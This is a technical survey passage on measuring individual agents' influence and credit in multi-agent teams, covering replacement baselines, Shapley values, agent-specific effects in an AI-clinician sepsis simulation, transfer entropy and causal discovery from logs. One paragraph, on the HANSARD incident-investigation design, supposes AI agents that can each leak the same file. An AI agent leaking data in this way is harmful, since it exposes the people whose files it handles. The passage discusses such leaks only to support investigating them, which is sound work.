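In the scout and carrier game, the team scores 0.85 on average. The table gives each agent's replacement effect when the teammate is free to respond:

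| What replaces the agent | Scout | Carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or an agent that stands still | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| An agent that picks a side at random | 0 | 0.35 |
| An agent with the same average mix of moves, ignoring what it sees | 0 | 0.35 |
| An agent that always goes left | −0.05 | 0.35 |

The team can't score without a scout, so the scout is essential by the first measure. But its policy contains no skill. It already picks a side at random, so replacing it with a random agent changes nothing. The carrier's policy does contain skill, because a carrier that picked at random would match the scout only half the time. The scout's score is slightly negative when the replacement is an agent that always goes left, because the carrier follows better in that direction.

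A report that gives only one of these numbers without naming the baseline is almost useless. *Agents that Matter* (2026), which studies language-model teams, therefore includes the substitute for each agent in the definition of its score.

The results of MACIE, the method that Weinberg proposed for explaining finished teams, show how much a random baseline can matter. Weinberg tested it on 90 short episodes across four small tasks, replacing agents with ones that chose actions at random:

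| Task | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid | 4.87 | 5.33 | – |
| Spreading out over landmarks | −6.60 | −9.41 | −10.46 |
| Chasing prey | −8.33 | 3.33 | – |
| Controlling traffic lights | −1.08 | −0.54 | −0.71 |

Seven of the ten agents have negative scores, which means that random actions would have done better. The agents followed simple greedy rules that Weinberg acknowledges were poor for these tasks, so the scores reflect the weakness of those rules at least as much as the agents' roles. For example, all three traffic lights score below zero, but this does not show that the junctions would be better off without lights.

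Parts of the paper's commentary contradict its own numbers. The discussion describes all the traffic agents as having positive scores. It also describes the three landmark agents as improving the result by 6.60 to 10.46 points, when they made it worse by those amounts. For the grid task, Weinberg reports that replacing one agent at a time changes the result by 4.87 and 5.33, the same numbers given as Shapley values, but a later comparison gives the single-replacement effects as 4.20 and 5.80. The method uses sampling to save time, but it drew 12 to 15 groups for teams that have only four or eight possible groups.

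A more serious problem is with the "synergy index", which is meant to measure whether a team achieves more than its members would separately. The index is the team's result minus the sum of the members' solo results, divided by the larger of the two. When both are negative, as in a task that gives only penalties, the division reverses the sign. The landmark team scored −73.4 and has an index of 0.461, which Weinberg interprets as 46 percent better than the sum of its members' solo results. By the paper's formula, the solo results must have added up to about −50, so the team did worse than that. MACIE combines several sensible ideas, but these experiments are too small and inconsistent to show that it works.

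### Learning whose actions don't matter

A random baseline can also show when an agent matters. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's importance at a given moment as the change in the team's total reward if its action were random. Testing every combination of agents and moments would take too long, so the paper's method, EMAI, learns which actions it can randomise with little effect on the reward.

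EMAI adds a "masking agent" for each member of a trained team. At every step, the masking agent sees what its partner sees and either keeps the partner's action or replaces it with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for randomising as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to its original level. After training, an agent counts as important if the masking agents rarely randomise its actions. The method needs only the agents' observations and actions, so it works without access to their networks.

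Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks, with 500 episodes for each experiment. At every step, they randomised the action of the agent that EMAI ranked highest and measured how much the reward changed. They divided this by the change from randomising the action of an agent picked by chance. EMAI's ratios were 11 to 118 percent higher than those of three other methods. In the largest battle, with 27 agents, the other methods did about as well as chance or worse.

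This test favours EMAI, because it uses the same randomisation that the method was trained to predict. Two other experiments are more convincing. In one, the researchers added noise to what EMAI's top-ranked agent saw, and the team's reward fell further than when they used another method's ranking. In the other, they replaced the top-ranked agent's action with one that had worked in a similar situation in a successful episode. In a football counterattack, this raised the reward by 1.44 with EMAI's ranking and changed it by between −0.63 and +0.07 with the other methods' rankings. So EMAI's rankings help to find places where a different action would change the result.

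They are less suitable for dividing credit. Training penalises any change in the team's reward, up or down, so an agent that ruins the team's chances can look as important as one that rescues them. Spare members can also make the results misleading. With the three carriers, the masking agents would do best by randomising the idler and any one carrier, provided the random carrier didn't get in the way. That carrier would look as unimportant as the idler, and chance could decide which of the three it was.

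### Measuring contributions without a reward

All these methods need a measure of how well the team did. The Intended Cooperation Values of Selmonaj and colleagues need only the agents' policies, because they measure how an action changes what teammates are inclined to do next. For each step of a run, the calculation is:

1. Put the agents in a random order and apply their actions one at a time.
2. Before and after an agent's action, work out the action probabilities of the teammates that come later in the order.
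3. Credit the agent with the increase in those teammates' certainty.

Certainty here is ln k + Σ p ln p, where k is the number of possible actions and p is the probability of each. It is zero when all the actions are equally likely and highest when one action has probability 1. The agent's final score is its average credit over the run. A second score, calculated the same way, measures whether the agents' action probabilities become more alike.

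Suppose that before the scout moves, the carrier has a 0.55 chance of going left, which corresponds to a certainty of only 0.005 nats. If the scout goes left, the carrier's chance of going left rises to 0.9 and its certainty to 0.368 nats, so the scout earns the increase, 0.363. If the scout goes right, it earns 0.188.

In the games that Selmonaj and colleagues study, the agents choose their actions at the same time, so the teammates in step 2 have already chosen theirs. The method credits an agent for what its move would have led them to prefer. This is why the name includes the word "intended", although the calculation does not identify any actual intention.

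A high score doesn't mean that the action helped. The scout would get the same high score if the carrier had learned to go to the wrong side 90 percent of the time. In a foraging game where all the agents had to surround the same apple, the scores mostly agreed with estimates of expected reward. When one agent stepped into place below an apple, its teammates became more certain of where to go and their expected reward rose.

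In a game of tag, by contrast, the prey became more certain of its next move as the predators closed in, presumably because it had little choice but to run, while its expected reward fell. The predators seemed to benefit from keeping several moves available. A rise in certainty can therefore come from a helpful teammate or from a threat, and an observer needs to know the task to tell which.

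## Did an action work through teammates or through the environment?

*Agent-Specific Effects*, by Triantafyllou and colleagues, uses a sepsis simulation in which an AI and a clinician treat one patient over several rounds. In each round, the AI proposes one of eight treatments, each a different combination of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation. The clinician either accepts the proposal or overrides it with another treatment. The team succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

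Suppose the AI proposes ventilation, the clinician lets it stand, and the patient dies. An investigator then works out that the patient would have lived if the AI had proposed antibiotics. The reason might be that the clinician would have rejected that proposal and given blood-pressure drugs, which would have saved the patient. In that case, proposing antibiotics would have helped only by prompting the clinician to override it, so the investigator's finding doesn't show that antibiotics were the better treatment or that the AI made a mistake.

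The investigator has calculated the total counterfactual effect, which is the expected change in a recorded run's outcome had one action been different:

total counterfactual effect = E[Y after the new action, given the recorded run] − Y in the recorded run

Here Y is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the average over all values of the noise that fit the recorded run. Everything after the changed action, including the clinician, responds as it normally would. The effect of proposing antibiotics is therefore 1 whether the antibiotics would have cured the patient or only the clinician's override would have. Someone deciding whether to retrain the AI needs to know which it was.

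### Mixing two versions of a run

Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced agent-specific effects to separate these cases. An agent-specific effect is the part of an action's effect on the outcome that passes through the later actions of chosen agents. To find the part that passes through the clinician, the calculation uses three versions of the run:

- In the altered run, the AI proposes antibiotics, and the clinician, the AI and the patient all respond as they normally would.
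- In the recorded run, the AI proposes ventilation and everything happens as it really did.
- In the mixed run, the AI proposes ventilation and then repeats its recorded proposals, but the clinician does whatever the clinician did in the altered run.

The clinician-specific effect is the expected outcome of the mixed run minus the outcome of the recorded run. If the clinician would have overridden the antibiotics with blood-pressure drugs, the mixed run includes that override, the patient lives, and the effect is 1. If the clinician would have accepted the antibiotics and they would have worked, the clinician acts the same way in the altered and recorded runs, so the mixed run is identical to the recorded run and the effect is 0.

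The researchers draw noise values that fit the recorded run, use the same values in both the altered run and the mixed run, and average the results over 100 draws.

In the mixed run, the clinician repeats the actions from the altered run, and may give a treatment that suited the patient there to a patient who is now in a different condition. The mixed run is therefore not a forecast of anything that could happen. The effect helps account for a difference between two runs, but it doesn't predict what would happen if somebody gave the clinician new instructions.

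### Why tracing the arrows gives wrong answers

An older approach is to draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and measure the effect that travels along some of the arrows. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also changes how well the drug works. A manufacturer that wants to remove the side effect needs to know how well the drug would work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

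A path-specific effect generalises this by letting the new action take effect along chosen arrows, while every other arrow carries the value it would have had under the old action. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives conditions under which experiments can determine such an effect.

In the sepsis case, the obvious way to isolate the AI's influence through the clinician is to block the arrow from the AI's proposal to the patient's next condition. This works for a single round, but Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example in which it fails over several. With the arrow blocked, the clinician sees the new proposal, but the patient gets the old treatment unless the clinician overrides the AI. The AI's later proposals stay as recorded.

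A clinician might ignore the AI's proposals and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A new proposal doesn't change this clinician's first decision, and the blocked arrow keeps it from changing the patient, so nothing later changes and the path-specific effect is always zero. Yet a different first treatment could have left the patient in critical condition by the next round, and the clinician would then have taken over. The calculation leaves out this effect through the clinician.

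Unblocking the arrow fixes this case but gives the wrong answer in another. If a clinician never overrides, the new treatment goes straight to the patient. The path-specific effect can then be positive, which credits the clinician with a recovery that would have happened without the clinician's intervention. The agent-specific effect is zero here, because the clinician does the same thing in every version.

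The two approaches differ in how they determine the clinician's actions. In the altered run, the AI and the clinician can respond to each other, so the clinician's actions reflect the whole exchange. But the outcome has to be measured with the actions the AI really took. A path-specific effect uses only two versions of the run, and Triantafyllou and colleagues show that combining these two sets of actions requires a third.

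### Varying the clinician's trust

The researchers trained the AI on slightly wrong probabilities so that it would disagree with the clinician. It overrated antibiotics and underrated blood-pressure drugs, so it proposed blood-pressure drugs less often than the clinician would have chosen them. A separate number set how much the clinician trusted the AI, and higher values made the clinician override it less often.

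For each level of trust, they generated 100 failed treatments and calculated the total counterfactual effect of every other action that either agent could have taken. They kept the 9,197 actions that would very probably have saved the patient (those with an effect of at least 0.8).

When the AI's action was changed, the average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero at full trust, when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific effect showed a weaker trend and remained positive even at full trust. When the clinician's action was changed, the part of the effect that passed through the AI grew with trust, because the clinician left more of the later decisions to the AI.

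At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40 percent of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, copying the clinician's altered behaviour into the recorded run would almost have been enough to change the outcome, even with the AI's proposal left as it was. An investigator looking only at the total effect would have concluded that the AI should have proposed something else. The 40 percent is a share of actions, not the average share of each effect that went through the clinician. It also covers only actions that would have had a very large effect, so it is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

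The effect is zero at full trust by definition, since a clinician who never overrides behaves identically in all three versions. Checking for this zero is still useful because the path-specific effect fails the check. Triantafyllou and colleagues also suggest that the measure could be used to estimate how much a clinician trusts an AI, but counting the overrides would be much easier.

### Dividing the whole effect

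The clinician-specific effect explains only part of the total effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, by Triantafyllou and colleagues, divides the entire effect between the agents' later actions and the state of the environment, here the patient's condition.

Their example is the failed treatment that would have had an 82 percent chance of success if the clinician had chosen blood-pressure drugs instead of ventilation at step 10. The drugs would have acted on the patient directly, and they would also have changed what both the AI and the clinician did afterwards. The calculation separates these by combining the old treatment with the new responses:

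| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions of both agents | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after the drugs | 0.374 |
| Blood-pressure drugs | As they would have been after the drugs | 0.82 |

Let Y(treatment, responses) stand for the expected outcome of such a combination, with "old" for what was recorded and "new" for what would have happened after the change. Then:

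- total counterfactual effect = Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = 0.82
- total agent-specific effect = Y(old, new) − Y(old, old) = 0.374
- reverse state-specific effect = Y(old, new) − Y(new, new) = −0.446

The last of these starts from the altered run and puts the old treatment back, while the agents carry on as if it had changed. The patient's chance drops by 0.446. Subtracting it from the agent-specific effect cancels Y(old, new) and leaves the total:

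total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

0.82 = 0.374 − (−0.446)

About 46 percent of the effect therefore passes through what the AI and the clinician would have done later, and about 54 percent through the change in the patient.

The ordinary state-specific effect, Y(new, old) − Y(old, old), measures the patient's part directly by changing the treatment and keeping all the later actions as recorded. However, this effect and the agent-specific effect don't generally add up to the total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins affect the disease alone, so each part has an effect of zero when measured separately, although the treatment works.

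The reverse effect guarantees that the parts add up, but it does so by assigning everything that depends on the combination to one side. Pearl proved two versions of the formula. In the drug example, one credits the entire cure to the drug's direct action and the other credits all of it to the proteins. The two versions agree in linear systems, where effects add, but there is no reason to expect a patient with sepsis to respond linearly.

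Triantafyllou and colleagues use the version that assigns such combined effects to the environment. The alternative would start with the patient and then add the agents' responses. Calculating it requires Y(new, old), the chance of success with the drugs at step 10 and all later actions as recorded, and it could give quite different shares. So 0.374 and 0.446 are one valid split of the 0.82. An analyst could calculate both versions and check whether the conclusion holds in both.

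The researchers also divide the environment's part among the states that follow the changed action. A state gets a large share if knowing the random events at that step would make the estimate much more certain. In the example, the patient's condition at step 13 gets nearly the whole share. In a test with 437 actions, a few states usually got most of the share, which could help an investigator decide which moments to look at. But the shares only show where the uncertainty lies, and the method can't divide the environment's part if nothing in a run is random.

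### Dividing the agents' part

The 0.374 still has to be divided between the AI and the clinician. Measuring each agent's effect separately doesn't work, because their actions can depend on each other. Suppose at step 12 of a recorded run, the AI proposed a useless treatment and the clinician replaced it with another useless one. In the altered run, the AI would have proposed a treatment that works, and the clinician would have accepted it. If the mixed run copies only the AI's new proposal, the clinician still overrides it. If it copies only the clinician's new decision, the patient gets the AI's useless treatment. The patient recovers only if the mixed run copies both, so each agent's separate effect is 0 and their joint effect is 1.

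Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value here, with the agent-specific effect of each group taking the place of the team's result. For two agents, the clinician's share is

½ × effect(clinician) + ½ × [effect(both) − effect(AI)]

which gives each agent 0.5 in this example.

They compared this with the separate effects on 600 failed treatments, again selecting alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8, which left 8,728 actions. The clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95 percent, whereas the Shapley shares add up to it by definition. As in the earlier experiment, the clinician's share fell to zero as trust rose, and the AI's grew to cover the agents' entire part of the effect. Both sets of sepsis results assume noise monotonicity, a condition on how the noise determines each outcome.

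### The planner that received zero

In the later paper's second experiment, two actors on a grid fetch coloured objects from boxes and deliver them. A language model acts as the planner. It sends the actors instructions on what to pick up and where to go, but it can't move anything itself. Some cells are coloured, and the team loses points when an actor crosses one. It loses far fewer if the actor is carrying an object of the same colour.

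In the recorded run, the planner told both actors to fetch pink objects and take them to the pink delivery point. The researchers asked what would have happened if the second actor had disobeyed and picked up a green object. The planner would have noticed and sent that actor to the green delivery point, and the first actor would have carried on as before. In one simulation of this change, the team's total rose from 183 to 199 points.

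The Shapley method gave all of the agents' part to the second actor and none to the first actor or the planner. The first actor's zero is easy to accept because that actor didn't respond. But the planner did respond, and the second actor followed the planner's instructions to go to the green delivery point.

The planner gets zero because the mixed run takes the second actor's moves from either the altered run or the recorded one, so they are already settled when the planner's instruction arrives. Changing the instruction then has no effect on the reward, whichever group of agents the planner joins. Any other agent that affects the task only by telling others what to do would also get zero. An observer looking for the team's leader could easily take that zero to mean that the planner was irrelevant.

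The researchers also changed the planner's own action so that it told the second actor to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same as before, but this time all of it passed through the second actor and none passed directly through the environment. The method therefore detects the planner's influence when an analyst changes the planner's instruction, but not when the planner passes on the effect of somebody else's action. Anyone using it on a team with a coordinator would need to test changes to the coordinator's own actions too.

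The grid also shows that the two parts of an effect can have opposite signs. The mixed run used to calculate the agents' part sends the second actor across the green cells but penalises it as if it were still carrying the pink object. The actor loses between 30 and 50 points per coloured cell, whereas in the recorded run it never lost more than about 25. Under the game's rules, the agents' part is therefore a loss, even though the actual alternative scored higher than the recorded run. The environment's part is a gain large enough to outweigh that loss, because it includes the benefit of carrying an object that matches the route. Percentages such as the 46 and 54 in the sepsis example make sense only when both parts have the same sign.

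### Computing cost and blame

Splitting the agents' part exactly soon becomes too slow as the team grows, as with other Shapley values, but sampling can reduce the work to roughly n(log n)² evaluations for n agents. Dividing the environment's part takes time proportional to the number of steps.

Running the agents can take a lot of computing time. Every altered run puts them in situations they didn't face in the recorded run, so the analyst has to query each agent again for its actions. On the grid, the language model accounted for more than 90 percent of the time needed to simulate one altered run, and each estimated effect used 100 such runs. The experiments had only a few agents and a few dozen steps. The researchers argue that many interesting cases are about this size, including people working with an AI. That seems fair for a hospital ward but less so for a large team of language models.

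Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the decomposition to apportion blame. Existing methods identify actions that would probably have prevented a failure, then assess what each agent could have foreseen. In the step 10 example, the clinician could be expected to know how blood-pressure drugs affect a patient, but perhaps not how the AI would change its later proposals, especially if they had never worked with that version of it. The researchers propose leaving out the AI's share of the effect, about 26.5 percent, and holding the clinician responsible for the remaining 73.5 percent.

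It is reasonable not to blame people for consequences they couldn't have predicted. The precision of the 73.5 percent is harder to defend, because the figure depends on the order in which the formula separates the agents from the environment. It also relies on the assumption that the clinician could foresee everything except the AI's responses. A clinician who had used the AI for a year might predict many of its responses, while even an expert might not predict how the patient would react three steps later. The decomposition can help an investigator decide which consequences to ask about, but the investigator still has to find out what the clinician knew.

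Blame is harder to assign when someone deliberately spreads a harmful act over several agents. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents in teams of AI agents, calculates the effect of removing an agent in two ways, once with all the other agents free to respond and compensate, and once with the analyst holding chosen events at their recorded values. If two agents can each leak the same file, removing either one has no effect when the other is free to act. The design therefore also compares the harm prevented by removing the whole team with the harm prevented by removing one agent at a time. A large gap suggests that the agents were interchangeable, so an investigator can examine them as a group.

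## Can influence be inferred from recorded behaviour alone?

Most of the calculations so far need the agents' policies, or a simulator that can replay a run with one thing changed. An outside observer often has only a log of what each agent did and when. Several methods use the order of events in such a log to look for influence.

### Predicting the next move

Granger causality, a test from economics, checks whether one agent's past moves help predict another's next move. The analyst predicts the carrier's moves from its own earlier moves, then predicts them again with the scout's earlier moves added. If the predictions improve, the scout "Granger-causes" the carrier. Granger's own method uses a linear model, as *A Local Approach for Information Transfer* (2018) explains.

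The physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a measure that isn't limited to linear relationships, called transfer entropy. For the influence of agent J on agent I, it is

T(J → I) = Σ p(iₙ₊₁, iₙ, jₙ) ln [p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ, jₙ) / p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ)]

Here iₙ₊₁ is I's next move, and iₙ and jₙ are the two agents' recent moves (the analyst chooses how many to include). The fraction compares the probability of I's next move given both pasts with its probability given only I's own past. If J's past adds no information about I's next move, the two probabilities are equal and the transfer entropy is zero.

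Suppose the scout picks a side at random at every step and the carrier responds one step later, with the usual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The transfer entropy from scout to carrier is 0.275 nats, the same as the mutual information between the scout's move and the carrier's response. The transfer entropy from carrier to scout is zero, so transfer entropy, unlike mutual information, has a direction. It is also unaffected by shared habits. If two agents both alternate between left and right, their moves have high mutual information but no transfer entropy, because each agent's past already predicts its next move.

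### A hidden signal that looks like a leader

The lamp from the earlier example can also make the scout look like a leader. Suppose the lamp points left or right at random at every step, the scout follows its signal one step later, and the carrier responds to it two steps later, with the same probabilities as before. The scout's last move matches the lamp signal the carrier is about to respond to, so the transfer entropy is 0.275 nats from scout to carrier and zero from carrier to scout. These are the same numbers as for a real leader and follower, although the scout still has no influence on the carrier.

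If the log records the lamp, the analyst can condition both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction on it, and the false influence disappears. Schreiber suggested this for known common causes but couldn't do it in one of his own examples. In data from a sleeping patient, transfer entropy was higher from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, and he warned that both might be responding to an external trigger.

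Among AI agents, the hidden common cause may be a shared plan. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) treats unrecorded strategic intent as such a cause. Comparing logs from different settings doesn't necessarily reveal a hidden cause, because one that works the same way in every setting also produces stable predictions, as *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) points out.

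The stage of training alone can make agents appear to influence each other when they don't. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, paired agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. For each pair, they calculated the transfer entropy, then shuffled one agent's moves 200 times to see what values chance would produce. With a sound test, about 5 percent of pairs would test positive for influence. Instead, all 2,000 pairs from a social dilemma and 99.95 percent of pairs from a coordination game did.

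The agents explored at random early in training and settled down later, so one agent's moves indicated the stage of training, which helped to predict the other's moves. When the researchers kept only the last third of each run, the rates fell to 3.05 and 11.8 percent. Shuffling moves only within short blocks of training time worked better, with rates of 5.25 and 5.50 percent, but the rate was still 9.8 percent in a version of the social dilemma with four learning agents. Ignoring weak links would not have solved the problem, because a cutoff high enough to remove every false link in the social dilemma would also have removed 21.7 percent of the real ones.

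### Two agents that matter only together

Suppose two scouts each toss a fair coin to choose a side. The carrier goes left if their last moves matched and right if they differed, a rule called exclusive-or. Given either scout's move alone, the carrier goes left half the time. The transfer entropy from each scout is therefore zero, although the two moves together determine the carrier's move.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use this case to argue against drawing networks from transfer entropies. An analyst can repair the calculation by including the other scout's past on both sides of the fraction, which gives each scout a score of 1 bit (0.693 nats). But the carrier's move contains only 1 bit of information in total, so the scores can't be each scout's separate contribution. James and colleagues conclude that an ordinary graph, with arrows between pairs, is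 the wrong kind of diagram here, and suggest a hypergraph, in which one link can join three or more agents.

The problem also arises in a practical task simulated by Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2019) in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning*. Two robots share a two-man saw that moves only if one pushes while the other pulls. The researchers measured how strongly the first robot's reward depended on the second robot's action, and compared this with the score of an imaginary robot that had no effect. The real partner scored higher in only 30 to 50 percent of runs. When they also accounted for the first robot's own action, they identified the real partner almost every time within 30 steps. In a larger team, an analyst may not know which actions to combine, because there are many possible groups: twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups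 of three.

### A leader too predictable to notice

If the scout alternates between left and right and the carrier copies each move one step later, the carrier alternates too. The carrier's past moves predict its next one perfectly, so the transfer entropy from the scout is zero. But if somebody forced the scout to go left twice in a row, the carrier would do the same.

*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) uses transfer entropy only to measure how much knowing the source helps to predict the target. It uses information flow to measure the effect of intervening on the source. Information flow has the same form as the average social-influence score, but its probabilities describe interventions. For the alternating scout, its value is the maximum, 0.693 nats. The log alone isn't enough to calculate this value, because the scout never makes the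 same move twice in a row.

Lizier and Prokopenko compared transfer entropy with information flow on a row of cells, each of which switches on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Some regions settled into a repeating pattern. Transfer entropy was almost zero there, while information flow stayed about as high as elsewhere, because changing a neighbour would still have changed the cell. Transfer entropy also showed apparent influence from cells two places away, which could not have any effect in one step, because their states correlated with those of the cells that did.

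### Looking for traces of one agent in another

Convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology, works backwards from the influenced agent. If the scout influences the carrier, the carrier's movements should contain traces of the scout's. The analyst therefore tries to reconstruct the scout's movements from the carrier's and checks whether the reconstruction improves as more of the recording is used.

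Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied this to three predators chasing a faster prey. The prey was a common cause of the predators' movements, since they all responded to it. To deal with this, the researchers made one predator ignore the prey and move erratically, like a double pendulum. They then looked for traces of its movements in those of the other two.

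The test detected strong traces of influence among predators programmed to move as if springs connected them, and none among predators that each simply chased the prey. Predators trained by reinforcement learning caught the prey far more often than either group, yet showed hardly more influence than the simple chasers. Their high reward therefore didn't show that they were coordinating. The test may have underestimated their coordination, though, because the trained predators had never trained with a teammate that moved like a pendulum. It also relied on an intervention, so it doesn't show that the method would have worked on the original recordings.

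### Peers who behave alike

Social scientists have the same problem when they study whether people influence their friends or classmates, because they can seldom replace a person to find out. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) examined whether behavioural data can show that a group's average behaviour affects its members. The average includes the members' own behaviour, so the two tend to move together, which Manski called the reflection problem.

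Suppose a team of identical robots works faster in brighter light, and each robot may also adjust its speed to the team's average:

speed = β × average speed + γ × light

If all the robots have the same light, their average speed is γ/(1 − β) times the light. Suppose that, in the log, every extra unit of light adds two crates an hour. The robots may be ignoring each other (β = 0, γ = 2), or half of the average speed may carry over to each robot (β = 0.5, γ = 1). Both explanations fit equally well, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. In Manski's linear model, β is identifiable only if the traits that define the groups are related to the traits that directly affect behaviour, but not too closely. An analyst who doesn't know which group each individual responds to can't infer this from the behaviour either.

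Records of individual friends' behaviour, like group averages, can't by themselves show whether one person influenced another. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) gives the example of two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have copied the other, or they may have become friends because both are thrill-seekers. If the records omit the trait that drew them together, one friend's past behaviour can predict the other's later behaviour even without any influence.

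Other researchers had hoped to detect influence from one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found this asymmetry. Influence can be identified if the data include either the traits that affect behaviour or the traits that determine who becomes friends. Teams of AI agents could have the same problem if a system connects agents because they have similar skills or tasks.

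### Learning the whole graph from logs

Causal discovery algorithms try to find all the links between variables at once. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are independent, either on their own or given other variables. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference* (2025) proposes running PC separately on each agent's observations, actions and rewards. MACIE, Weinberg's method, learns a graph that includes links between agents, then fits equations to it to simulate interventions.

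The PC algorithm has the same problems. It assumes no hidden common causes, and in the exclusive-or example it would remove both scouts' links at the first step. Errors in the resulting graph would carry over to any equations fitted to it.

In *CAMO*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well several algorithms could recover the known causal graph of a simulated delivery platform run by language-model agents. The graph's variables were features of the agents' behaviour and the platform's results, not individual agents. The researchers scored each algorithm's graph from 0 to 1, where 1 means it contains every real link and no false ones. Four standard algorithms that used only recorded data scored between 0.13 and 0.26. The best of these, the PC algorithm, still added 15 false links and reversed 5 real ones.

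CAMO, which combines the records with a language model's background knowledge and interventions in the simulator, scored up to 0.96. Interventions explain only part of the difference, because a method that used only a language model's knowledge scored 0.74, and another that combined such knowledge with the records scored 0.85. In a separate test, removing the interventions from CAMO raised the number of corrections its graph needed from 5 to 10.

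The researchers also used the graphs to choose interventions in two other simulated societies. For each of the three outcomes studied, 60 percent of the five factors that CAMO ranked highest were effective, compared with 16 to 40 percent for the PC algorithm and another log-only method.

A model can also predict well and still have the wrong causal graph. In *CausaLab* (2026), an AI agent had to work out the rules of simulated environments. With six variables, it answered 92 percent of questions correctly when it could only observe, but its graphs scored 0.47. When it could also intervene, it answered 80 percent correctly and its graphs scored 0.80. More observations may not help. *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) reports that interventions recovered the true graph in simulated physical scenes, while the same number of extra observations left the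 direction of six links unresolved. Neither study involved teams of agents.

### What logs can support

Logs are useful for choosing which links to test. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) studied how one kind of error leads to another in failed runs of language-model agents. They proposed a link if the first error usually came earlier and the second was more common in runs that contained the first. They then repaired the first error in recorded runs, let the agents' reasoning continue from there, and had a language model judge whether the second error still appeared.

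Hou and colleagues use only the links that passed this test to explain failures, but they keep some untested links to find further errors. Error detection was best with these untested links included for four of the five openly available models they compared, which suggests that a correlation can help locate errors even when it doesn't show what caused them.

Logs can also support estimates of influence if they include all the common causes. Suppose the scout obeys the lamp 80 percent of the time, and the carrier responds only to the lamp. The carrier goes left in 76 percent of runs when the scout does and in 34 percent when it doesn't, which looks like strong influence. To correct for the lamp, an analyst can use the back-door adjustment:

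p(carrier left if the scout is forced left) = Σ p(carrier left | scout left, lamp) × p(lamp)

The sum covers both positions of the lamp. Whatever the scout does, the carrier goes left 90 percent of the time when the lamp points left and 20 percent of the time when it points right. The adjusted chance is therefore 55 percent for either move by the scout, which correctly shows no influence.

Influence is easier to infer from records of artificial agents than from records of people, because a developer can record everything that each agent observes. But the log must also contain enough variety. If the scout always went the way the lamp pointed, the analyst could not tell from the log whether the carrier was following the scout or the lamp.

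## What must be true for a counterfactual estimate to be right?

An analyst who can rerun the agents, or who has a model of them, avoids many of the problems with logs. The estimates still depend on assumptions about the agents. The analyst can check some of these, but no experiment can test the ones about what an agent would have done in one past run.

### What the carrier remembered

To find out how the carrier would have responded to a different move, the analyst has to rerun its policy with the same view and memory, as Jaques and colleagues did.

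Suppose a carrier remembers whether the scout's last move was helpful. If it was, the carrier copies the scout, and if not, it does the opposite. If both cases are equally common and the analyst leaves out the memory, the carrier appears to go left half the time whatever the scout does, so the social-influence score is zero. If the analyst includes the memory, the score reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats in every run. Leaving out memory can also make influence appear where there is none, because an earlier event that both agents remember is a hidden common cause, like the lamp.

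### Who moved first

If two agents act in the same step, the analyst has to know which one moved first. Suppose the carrier moves first and the scout responds, but each combination of moves is as common as before. A model trained to predict the carrier's move from the scout's would fit the data well, and an analyst who relied on it would credit the scout with 0.275 nats of influence that it doesn't have. Timestamps may not show the order, because a log may record when one agent sent a message but not when the other read it.

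The order also determines what to hold fixed. If the scout opens a door and the carrier reacts to the open door, an analyst who keeps the door open in every version removes the influence they meant to measure. For this reason, when Jaques and colleagues measured influence from one step to the next, their learned model had to predict how a different move would have changed both the environment and the teammate's memory.

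### Actions the agent rarely takes

A learned model of the carrier is least reliable for moves that the scout rarely makes. If the scout goes left 99 percent of the time, a thousand runs contain about ten in which it goes right. Suppose the carrier went left in two of those ten. The best estimate of its chance of going left when the scout goes right is 0.2, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.56. Some methods give both of the scout's moves equal weight, which makes the score depend heavily on this uncertain estimate. If the scout has never gone right, the model's estimate is a guess based on other situations.

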